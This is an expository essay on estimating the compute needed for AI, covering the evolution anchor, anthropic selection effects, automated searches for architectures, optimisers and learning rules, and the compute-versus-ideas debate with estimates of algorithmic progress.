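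Shulman and Bostrom had already responded to the demand for realism by doubting that a close copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. They suggested an artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They also considered letting robots evolve in the real world, where physics wouldn't have to be simulated, but that could take millions of years.

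Nobody knows which parts of nature made evolution work, so it is hard to tell what a simplified world can leave out. It may be safe to omit parasites but not rivals that keep getting cleverer, and a world with too little variety might reward a handful of fixed tricks. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to identify the simplest world that could still produce intelligence. They gave up because they realised they would be guessing what evolution might need instead of measuring what it had needed. This is a serious problem for the anchor, which was appealing because it was based on something that had actually happened.

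### Was Earth lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom compared a universe where intelligence develops on most planets that have life with one where it develops on only one in 10^1000. In either universe, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet, because otherwise no one would be there to ask. This is called an observation selection effect. In the second universe, a faithful simulation of Earth would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, and an estimate of the computation needed would have to include the failed planets too.

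How much it matters depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people exist, each in a numbered room: ten if it lands heads, a thousand if it lands tails. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone would be in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people would be if it landed tails, so she should think heads a hundred times likelier. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that her existence favours possibilities with more people in them. That makes tails a hundred times likelier before she learns where her room is, so the two effects cancel and she should think heads and tails equally likely.

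Accepting SIA nearly removes the worry about luck, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom noted that someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if the other evidence favored the opposite conclusion by a trillion trillion to one. Many people would take that as a reason to distrust SIA. SIA also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us should be certain that they exist.

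Under SSA, the existence of humans is not evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, but the intelligence of other animals is. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, and their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately. Humans could have existed without any of this happening, so it suggests that evolving fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems isn't very hard. This evidence can't rule out luck that all these animals share, such as the origin of neurons. It also doesn't cover the last step from elephant to human intelligence, for which there is only one example, though humans may have prevented others by filling the niche first.

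The timing of evolution on Earth is also evidence of how many very unlikely steps it required. Robin Hanson imagined people who each have an hour to pick several locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. Among them, the hard locks all take about the same time, however hard they are, and the time left over is about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. Earth is about four and a half billion years old and will stay habitable for somewhat more than a billion more, which fits only a few very unlikely steps. Shulman and Bostrom put the number below eight, with at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument at most moderately.

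Allowing for the rarity of intelligence increases the computation needed, but by a smaller factor than the rarity itself. In the hard-step model, the chance of completing *n* steps in time *t* grows as *t^n*. Suppose only one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads, which is Hanson's median estimate, and that six hard steps are responsible. Running the simulation about 2,000 times longer would then make up for the rarity, since 2,000^6 is roughly 10^20. With three steps, it would have to run about five million times longer. Erdil's own adjustment was at most a factor of 10^6, for a total of 10^47 FLOP. He added that no adjustment is needed if the abilities that matter all appeared in the last ten million years, because that period is probably too short to contain a hard step.

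### A trillion times more compute

In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what people could have built if they had suddenly received a trillion times more compute in 2020, with no better ideas than they already had. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so a similar project could have used 10^35, worth $200 quadrillion at 2026 prices. He imagined five projects:

- OmegaStar, a gigantic version of the system that learned to play StarCraft, trained on a huge range of games and on text
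- Amp(GPT-7), a far larger successor to GPT-3, with many copies dividing up a problem
- Crystal Nights, simulated evolution, named after a Greg Egan story about digital creatures
- Skunkworks, automated engineering that generates designs and tests them in detailed simulations
- Neuromorph, a simulated brain based on scans, with automated search supplying the details that scans miss

Only Crystal Nights relies on blind search to find intelligence. Skunkworks and Neuromorph use trial and error inside a framework that people designed, while OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) scale up existing learning algorithms. Crystal Nights still needed a shortcut, because its compute budget was a million times smaller than Cotra's estimate of 10^41. Kokotajlo proposed to start with small brains but use only a fraction of the compute on them. He thought a millionfold reduction was plausible because tiny brains account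 for nearly all of Cotra's total.

Kokotajlo didn't expect anyone to have so much compute soon, but he wanted to change people's forecasts of what smaller increases could achieve. Cotra's forecast implied about a 50% chance that twelve more powers of ten would be enough for transformative AI. Someone who found the five projects convincing might say 80%, and if they spread the extra probability evenly, their median date would move to the late 2030s.

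One reviewer saw no reason to spread the probability evenly across the powers of ten, arguing that a plan that works with a trillion dollars doesn't show what a million dollars can do. Kokotajlo replied that someone with no idea how much steel a local bridge needs, on learning how much went into the longest bridge in the world, should drop the very high guesses and put more trust in all the lower ones. He also thought it overconfident to treat eleven powers of ten as much more likely to be the answer than thirteen.

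Another critic answered with an example involving two coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin is heads. If it is tails, the player scores 2 or 3 depending on the second coin. Seeing that the second coin rules out a 3 doesn't make a score of 1 more likely, because that depends only on the first coin. Similarly, a route to AI that needs little computation may depend on some discovery about which the five projects provide no evidence. Kokotajlo accepted much of this, but maintained that anyone 80% confident that twelve extra powers of ten of computing power would be enough should be at least 25% confident that six would be. For blind search, the critics have the stronger argument. Kokotajlo granted that his calculations for Crystal Nights probably count against a version with only six extra powers of ten.

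### A route nobody may take

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. In one of the essay's imaginary arguments, somebody adds up the computation of every brain before modern humans, gets about 10^43 operations, and concludes that AGI is a long way off. Yudkowsky replied that engineers and evolution use computation so differently that evolution's total is almost useless for estimating how much engineers will need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that comparing FLOP seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and future AIs use them.

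Yudkowsky thinks the compute needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building it, and falls as they learn. A forecaster would need a graph of that knowledge and another of the hardware required at each level of knowledge, and neither exists. A fictional Moravec in the essay gives the best reply. He says his calculation can't be worthless, because evolution is stupid and engineers with as much computation as it needed should also succeed. Yudkowsky answers that by the same logic, the supercomputers of the time should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders.

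His objection is strongest against using 10^41 as a guess at how much computation would likely be needed. It is weaker against using the figure as an upper bound, but that bound is nearly two billion years of world output, plus an uncertain amount for the environment and for luck, so it rules out very little.

Later events partly support both sides of the debate over Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her with being right that progress would follow growing compute, and notes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky thought might arrive first has not appeared. Her median date in the 2050s now looks too late, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. The evolution anchor had little effect on either result. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and a forecast based only on a brain-sized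 network with a horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same date.

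## What has automated search for learning algorithms found, and at what cost?

Nobody has tried to repeat evolution on a computer, but since 2016 several teams have run automated searches for parts of learning algorithms, and a few of these searches have beaten the human designs of the time. Three of the better-documented ones used between about 3 × 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, at least 19 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's estimate for evolution. They needed so little compute because people had already settled most of the design, so the results are hard to interpret unless we know what each search could change.

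### Layouts for neural networks

The layout of a neural network is the arrangement of its layers: how many there are, how wide they are, and which ones feed into which. Engineers used to choose it by experience and trial. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) instead used a second, much smaller network, called a controller, to choose the layout one setting at a time from fixed options. For image recognition, each layer used filters, which are small pattern detectors that the network slides across the picture. The controller chose the filters' height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), how many there were (from four options), and which earlier layers to connect to. The computer then built the network, trained it, and measured its accuracy on images held back from training. After each batch of results, the controller became more likely to repeat the choices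 that had scored well.

The search trained 12,800 layouts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, using 800 graphics chips (GPUs) at once. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that the whole project took three to four weeks on those GPUs, or roughly 400,000 to 540,000 GPU-hours. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images. The error rate was 3.74% for the closest human-designed network and 3.46% for another human design, which saved parameters with a technique that Zoph and Le did not use.

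Besides writing the menu, Zoph and Le decided where to put two layers that shrink the image, had the controller design blocks of three layers instead of single layers, and tuned the training settings after the search. The network the controller designed had an error rate of 4.47%, worse than the human design's 3.74%. It reached 3.65% only after they added 40 filters to every layer.

In a second experiment, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of the language models of that time. A model built from the cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard set of news text, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. (Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The menu allowed about 6 × 10^16 cells (56 bits), and the controller could test only 15,000 (about 14 bits). Either the controller had learned to search very efficiently,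 or good cells were common.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found evidence that good designs were common. They picked layouts at random from a menu of this kind, trained them all a little, and kept training only the promising ones. On CIFAR-10 this reached an error of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On the news text it scored 56.4 against ENAS's published 56.3, though they couldn't reproduce the ENAS figure from the code its creators had released. Zoph and Le's controller had easily beaten random search. But Li and Talwalkar thought such comparisons unfair when random search has to train every candidate in full, because it needs far less computation if it can stop weak candidates early.

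DARTS, a more advanced method, still beat this simple baseline. Li and Talwalkar then added weight sharing to random search, so that all the candidates used a single set of parameters instead of each training from scratch. This version set a record for architecture search on the news text and came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10. They also checked twelve recent papers on new search methods. None could be reproduced exactly, because each lacked some of the code, random seeds or tuning details.

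If random picks do nearly as well as a trained controller, most of the credit belongs to the people who designed the search space. A human idea also reduced the computation required. The first searches needed thousands of GPU-days, while weight sharing, which reduces the work of evaluating each candidate, needs about as much computation as fully training one network.

### The disputed bill for the Evolved Transformer

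Published estimates of what one of these searches consumed differ by a factor of 88. *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), by David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le of Google, describes the search. It aimed to improve the Transformer, the layout that people designed in 2017 and that most language models still use in some form. The search started with the Transformer, mutated it, trained the variants on English-to-German translation, and dropped the weak ones early. The winner set a record on that task, and a smaller version matched the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters.

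Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, who were outside Google, estimated the search's cost and carbon emissions in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They knew that the search had taken 979 million training steps, but not how much electricity it had used, so they extrapolated from a large Transformer that took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 chips. They estimated that the search would cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million at cloud prices. They also estimated that it emitted about as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes, including fuel, a comparison that became famous.

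*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by Patterson and colleagues including So, Liang and Le, used Google's own records.

| | Strubell and colleagues' estimate | Patterson and colleagues' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 8 P100 chips for 274,120 hours | 200 TPUv2 chips for 6.8 days |
| Electricity | 656 MWh | 7.5 MWh |
| Carbon dioxide | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

Most of the gap, a factor of 18.7, arose because Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search tested large models throughout, when it had used small ones as stand-ins. The remaining factor of nearly five arose because Google's TPUs (chips it designs for machine learning) and data centres needed much less electricity for the same work than P100s in an average American data centre.

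Outsiders can't inspect Google's records, but they can compare the figure of 200 chips for 6.8 days, or about 32,600 chip-hours, with the table by Strubell and colleagues. That table includes a second line, for a search on TPUs, which lists 32,623 hours and a price of $44,000 to $147,000. The table therefore already contained about the right price, but almost everybody quoted the other line.

If a researcher costs a laboratory $500,000 a year, a round number chosen for illustration, the mistaken estimate equals about two to six years of one researcher's time, which makes automated search look extravagant. The corrected estimate equals one to three and a half months. At the 2026 price worked out earlier, the search's 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP would cost about $6,000, which is less than the researcher costs in a week. These figures all exclude any trial searches run before the final one.

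These figures also leave out the cost of the people who ran the search. If So, Liang and Le each spent six months on the project, which is a guess, their time would have cost $750,000 at the same rate, at least five times the corrected cloud bill. The computer took over testing variants, but three skilled people still had to decide how to describe a layout, which mutations to allow and when to give up on a candidate.

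### Learning programs from basic mathematics

Architecture search changes only the network, not the algorithm that trains it. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved the algorithm itself. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, one to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. All three parts started empty. Mutation could insert, delete or change instructions, which were basic operations such as adding two vectors or multiplying two matrices. The search repeatedly copied and mutated the programs that did best on small test problems.

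The team first used artificial data labelled by randomly generated neural networks. Starting from empty programs, evolution produced a neural network trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. The team then allowed more kinds of instruction and tested programs on distinguishing pairs of categories from CIFAR-10, where the best evolved program was slightly more accurate than a simple hand-designed network.

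A third set of experiments started from an existing algorithm and changed the problem. When the algorithm was prone to memorising its examples, evolution added noise in a way that resembled dropout, a well-known human remedy. When it had to learn quickly, evolution made the learning steps shrink over time, also a standard human technique.

Of all the searches covered here, this one left the most to evolution. It could do so because the tests were small enough for one processor core to evaluate thousands of programs a second, which allowed many more bits of search than the architecture searches had. Programs also got partial credit, since one that predicted slightly better than chance scored slightly higher. But the team had chosen the three-part frame and a set of instructions suited to machine learning, and researchers already knew the best of what the search discovered. Nobody has shown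 that the same method would discover anything new with more compute.

Later researchers have mostly given their searches less freedom. According to *OPTScientist* (2026), a search over unrestricted code produces many programs that don't run or that nobody can check, while a narrow search finds only variants of known methods. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) points out that even searches that look open, such as AutoML-Zero and the 2021 search for reinforcement-learning formulas discussed earlier, build their candidates from a library of operations that people chose.

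### Lion

The most practical product of program search is an optimiser called Lion. An optimiser is the part of a learning algorithm that sets how far to move each parameter, given the direction of improvement. The usual choice, Adam, keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses the second average to adjust the step size. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports another Google team's search for a better optimiser, which produced Lion.

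The search started from a version of Adam and mutated its code using a library of mathematical functions. Each candidate optimiser trained a small model for at most about twenty minutes on one chip. The researchers then put the remaining candidates through increasingly large tests to weed out methods that work only on small models. The whole effort took the equivalent of about 3,000 days on one TPUv2 chip, roughly twice as much computing as the Evolved Transformer search. If the chips ran as fast as they did in that search, this is about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or $13,000 at 2026 prices.

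The program that came out was cluttered with instructions that made little difference, and people tidied it by hand. What remained fits in two lines. If *g* is the current gradient and *m* a running average of past ones, then at the usual settings:

- direction of the step = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)
- new *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Taking the sign makes every parameter move by the same amount, up or down. The *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) explains that Lion saves memory by keeping one running average where Adam keeps two. In the team's tests, Lion cut the computation for training some image models by up to a factor of five, but on language models it performed only similarly to Adam or slightly better.

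Lion is also short enough for a person to read. According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers for language models, this makes it easier to analyse, implement and compare with hand-designed optimisers. The review also warns that an optimiser found on small models needs careful checking before anyone relies on it at full scale, and that this checking can easily cost more than the search did.

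### A learning rule discovered from games

The strongest result so far is in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a video game. Every such method is built around an update rule, which determines how the agent changes in response to the results of its actions. Researchers have written these rules by hand for decades. A team at Google DeepMind replaced the rule with a neural network, trained that network automatically, and called the result DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*, the project page for their paper in *Nature*).

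As an agent plays, its network outputs the probability of each action, as usual, along with extra predictions, which are long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the action probabilities and the predictions. The agent then shifts its outputs towards these targets. The meta-network's parameters are random at first, so the targets are useless and the agents learn nothing.

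The researchers then measure how much reward the agents earn after following the targets, and work backwards through the agents' learning steps to calculate how each parameter of the meta-network should change to increase that reward. They call this direction of change the meta-gradient. Hundreds of agents in different games share one meta-network, which gradually gets better at producing targets that help agents learn. After training, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents on games that were not part of its training.

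The outer search here is also gradient descent, so it has the advantage over mutation described earlier. It can also make updates before an agent finishes learning, because the meta-gradient is computed over only a short stretch of the agent's updates. Byrnes's worry that an outer search would get a few dozen bits from very long runs therefore doesn't apply to this kind of method, at least when the environments are fast-running games.

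DiscoRL builds on *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 paper by several of the same people, which let the search decide both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. They trained that earlier rule in simple settings such as grid worlds, but used complex games for DiscoRL from the start. They trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. For the second, Disco103, they added ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of game-like environments.

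The *Nature* paper reports that Disco57 beat every published hand-designed rule on the Atari games, including DeepMind's own MuZero, which plans ahead. Its typical score was 13.86, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Disco57 was trained on Atari, so its results on unfamiliar games matter more. It beat MuZero on ProcGen, which it had never encountered, and would have come third in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103 reached human level in the survival game Crafter and came close to MuZero in the puzzle game Sokoban.

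Oh and colleagues also found that the rule improved as they added more games and more varied ones, and that it worked for agents much larger than those it had learned from. They found that some of the extra predictions signalled upcoming large rewards or changes in how random the agent's behaviour would be, though no one had told the system to predict these things.

Finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPUv3 cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, that is about 10^22 FLOP, or $22,000 at 2026 prices. That is a little over two weeks of the imaginary researcher's pay, while hand-designed rules like MuZero took teams of specialists years. The $22,000 covers only the successful run, not the research that made it possible. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps of play per Atari game, about three times the 200 million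 usually given to a single agent.

Outside tests have been less flattering. Gaspard trained small agents on six standard tasks for 4 million steps each, using either Disco103 or DQN, a hand-designed method that DeepMind published in 2015. Disco103 won on two of the six:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
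| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard's agents were far smaller than DeepMind's, trained for much less time, and read the game's memory instead of its picture, so his test gives little evidence of how the rule performs at the scale it was built for. He used only five agents for each task, and their scores varied a lot. Still, Disco103 is not simply better than the rules people write, because a ten-year-old method can beat it when the agents are small and the training is short.

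Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested the rule on tasks further from its training, in which two or more agents have to cooperate while all of them are learning. In a navigation task, Disco103 did worse than MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method, in short runs but better in runs eight times longer. In a cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their training partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The two systems also differed in network size and in how they reused past experience, so the rule may not fully explain these differences in performance.

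People still designed much of DiscoRL, including the meta-network, the format of the predictions and the mathematics of the meta-gradient, and they did difficult engineering to fit the calculation onto the chips. They also supplied the games. Atari games are carefully made, with a clear goal and a difficulty that people find interesting, and the rule improves when it has more such games to learn from. If progress depends on the supply of good games, human design could become the bottleneck.

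Gaspard's main experiment tried to remove human design from the training games. He generated games from random neural networks, screened them with a version of DQN to make sure there was something to learn, and trained a new learning rule on sixteen of them for 224.8 million steps. The trained rule did better than its random starting point on all 26 games he tested, including the six human-designed tasks. But it did worse than DQN on all six, and it had received less than a hundredth of Disco57's training. The experiment used 616 GPU-hours and was too small to settle whether random games could ever replace designed ones. His random games also still contained a good deal of human design, such as a reward at every step for following a hidden strategy.

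### Is it all just optimisation?

By 2018 there was a large literature on evolving programs, and it contained many boastful claims. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the celebrated results and concluded that they were "just optimizations" inside frameworks that people had built. He said that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help, defining non-trivial software as a program that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write.

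His favourite bad example was a system advertised as writing software autonomously. It took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi" and some stray characters, and more than six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans". He also quoted a review of the field that found no evolved program with more than two nested loops.

He offered two explanations. One is that evolution needs far more compute than anybody has, which he supported with Shulman and Bostrom's figures. If that were the whole explanation, faster computers would eventually solve the problem. The other is that working programs are scattered through an enormous space with no path of small improvements between them. In that case, faster computers would help very little, for the reasons given earlier about partial credit.

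AutoML-Zero is the best candidate for a counterexample. It started from empty programs, and Yampolskiy allowed the use of existing building blocks. Whether the result was non-trivial depends on how one reads his one-hour test. A programmer who knows how to train a small neural network could write one from those building blocks in well under an hour, but one who had never heard of gradient descent would have to invent it first, which took the profession decades. The test measures typing and ordinary problem-solving, so it works badly for a discovery that is quick to write down once somebody has made it. Lion is also quick to write down, but it fails his "from scratch" condition because the search began with a version of Adam.

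*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats writing a sorting routine as a single-player game in which each move adds an instruction. An agent playing this game found faster ways to sort a handful of numbers than experts had found in years of trying. The result is hardly trivial, but it is still optimisation, since people had specified exactly what a correct answer was and asked for a quicker one.

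Yampolskiy's narrower claim has held up well. Nobody has used mutation and selection alone to produce a sizeable program, such as a web browser or the full software for training a language model. In every success described here, people chose the goal and the building blocks. Each search was also limited to something manageable: a few lines of code, a menu of layouts, or a network whose parameters gradients can adjust smoothly. DiscoRL avoids searching the scattered space of programs by making the learning rule a network. This supports his second explanation over his first, because the team got further by changing what they searched than they could have by searching the space of programs harder.

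DiscoRL started from a random rule and ended with one that outperformed MuZero on several benchmarks, using predictions that its designers had to study afterwards to interpret. Like training a language model, this search is optimisation, but calling it "just optimisation" wrongly suggests that it can only polish what people have already made.

Yampolskiy ended by challenging the field to prove him wrong with an experiment that evolves non-trivial software from scratch. He also guessed that advanced AI would come before evolved software, the reverse of what enthusiasts expected, because only an intelligent judge could score candidate programs well enough. Newer systems such as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve roughly follow that order, but in them the trained model writes the candidate programs and ordinary code scores them.

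## Has AI advanced through more compute or through better ideas?

Some of the searches described above became practical only because of ideas such as weight sharing. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether AI as a whole has advanced through such ideas or mainly through faster computers.

### A million times too slow

Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, blamed the disappointing progress of AI on computers that were about a million times too slow. He based this figure on the human visual system, which he estimated processes ten images a second, each with a million pixels, and applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each image. The PDP-10, a common laboratory computer, needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to one image, so the visual system was about 1.6 million times faster.

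Moravec thought the shortage of computing power distorted research, because researchers spent their time looking for methods that needed little computation, without evidence that such methods existed. He compared this to designing a perfect aeroplane from first principles. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and that engineers can refine the wings afterwards. Faster machines would also let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment. He believed that a network of many processors could end the shortage within ten years.

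John McCarthy, who had named the field and ran the laboratory where Moravec was a student, was unconvinced. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even on computers a billion times faster. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence with the right program, but granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

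Moravec had claimed that people already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this false, citing Moravec's own figures. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take about two days, or nine hours on a newer machine, so anyone who knew how to make a computer see by brute force could have demonstrated it on a single picture.

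This is a good test of a finished method but a poor test of one that has to learn, because a program that practised on a million pictures would have needed about 5,000 years on a PDP-10. In the later essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec accepted that a lack of concepts might explain AI's failures at reasoning, but he called the same explanation "preposterous for sensing" because sounds and images contain so much raw data.

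Moravec noted that computers had been improving tenfold every five years, a rate that would have made them a million times faster by 2006. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet, trained on graphics chips, made the breakthrough in image recognition by easily winning a major competition. AlexNet was largely an enlarged version of networks from the late 1980s, and it became possible only once there were fast enough chips and enough labelled photographs. But nobody had a usable form of the idea in 1976, so McCarthy was right that more computing power alone would not have been enough.

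In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". When a program needed a lot of computation to match a person, he took this as proof that its designers did not understand the task. He complained that chess programs substituted computation for understanding.

### The bitter lesson

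Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from chess. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if their compute were fixed, which makes adding their own knowledge one of the few ways to get better results. But compute keeps getting cheaper, so within a few years a general method that can use more of it overtakes the methods that rely on that knowledge.

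He gave four main examples. In 1997 the program that defeated the world chess champion relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed ones.

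Go is the hardest of these for McCarthy to explain. In 2007 he wrote that Go programs were very bad because they did not divide a position into parts and analyse each one, as people do. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, although nobody had programmed it to do this. Its networks may have learned something similar from millions of positions.

People invented search and learning, the general methods Sutton recommended, so his lesson does not imply that compute needs no design. A chess program that looks eight moves ahead, with about 35 legal moves each time, would have to examine about two trillion final positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the decision, which at best reduces the total to about three million with no loss of accuracy. Pruning uses no knowledge of chess and makes extra compute much more effective, so it is the sort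 of idea Sutton favours. He advises people to work on ideas that become more useful as compute grows.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people were still doing the intellectual work and had only moved it elsewhere. They chose each network's layout, designed the training procedure, and built huge labelled datasets, which he regarded as another way of putting human knowledge into the system. The designers of the convolutional image networks that Sutton praised had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks argued that a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. He wanted researchers to count everything a method requires, including human ingenuity, electricity and special chips.

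His general point has held up better than his example. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into patches and gave them to a Transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks do. It did worse than them when trained on about a million pictures but better when trained on 300 million, and it took less computation to train than the best of its rivals. More data had made up for the missing knowledge. But Brooks would point out that people had invented the Transformer and collected the 300 million pictures.

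One reader of Brooks's post thought both men were right. He wrote that the trick is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones, and that it is not at all obvious how to do that.

Sutton disagrees with the many people who now treat large language models as the best evidence for the bitter lesson. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that these models learn to imitate what people write, not to predict what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal in the sense he cares about. They use a great deal of compute but also depend on a vast amount of human knowledge, so he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He and David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, had made a similar case that April in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Laboratories already train language models partly by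 rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which is a step toward learning from experience, but these models still start from human text.

### Dividing the credit

Historical examples can't show how much of the progress came from more compute and how much from better ideas, so researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a language model from 2023 predicts text as well as one from 2019 but took 1/81 of the compute to train, efficiency rose 81-fold in four years, or threefold a year.

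Nobody retrains every old model, so researchers usually work backwards from published results. They estimate how much performance should have improved from extra compute alone and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists measure technological progress in a similar way, as the growth left over after counting workers and machines. Both methods have the same weakness, which is that the remainder includes anything the calculation omits. Better training data, for example, usually counts as algorithmic progress.

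The best-known estimate for language models comes from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of them by Anson Ho and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports their estimate as a rise in efficiency of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, while training compute rose by about seven powers of ten. Counted in powers of ten, algorithms would then account for nearly 40% of the combined gain. The rise in efficiency works out at about 2.5-fold a year, though people usually quote Ho's figure as threefold.

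Later estimates vary widely. The economist Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that Ho's total may be about ten times too high, because compute and measured efficiency rose together and are hard to separate. That would reduce the gain to about twofold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other estimates. Some cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, while others also cover the later stages that make the model a better assistant or problem-solver.

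| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5× | 8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Pretraining | 2.5× | 100× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3× | 240× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Whole process | 3.5× | 530× |
| Ho (2026) | Whole process | 10× | 100,000× |

Over five years, the highest estimate implies about 13,000 times as much progress as the lowest. This is partly because the estimates measure different things, and the later stages of training have improved quickly. Progress is also hard to estimate because laboratories have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues mention a simpler measure, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. They report that better algorithms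 cut this time 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, in line with the middle of the table.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, such as an older optimiser or an older way of encoding each word's position, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error. Most of these swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

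The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would make the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, but in the experiment it was only 7.9 times as efficient. The team estimated from other people's results that inventions it had not tested, such as better ways of choosing data, would add less than another factor of ten. The total for small models is therefore less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

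They think this is because some inventions help more at larger scales. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how fast the errors fell. Some error always remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest falls roughly in proportion to *C*^−α, where *C* is the training compute and α measures how quickly the error falls as compute grows. The Transformer had a higher α than the LSTM, so its advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the amounts of training compute used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

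Most of the other inventions did not follow this pattern. The team also tested a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components, and it lagged behind the modern one by about the same factor at every size.

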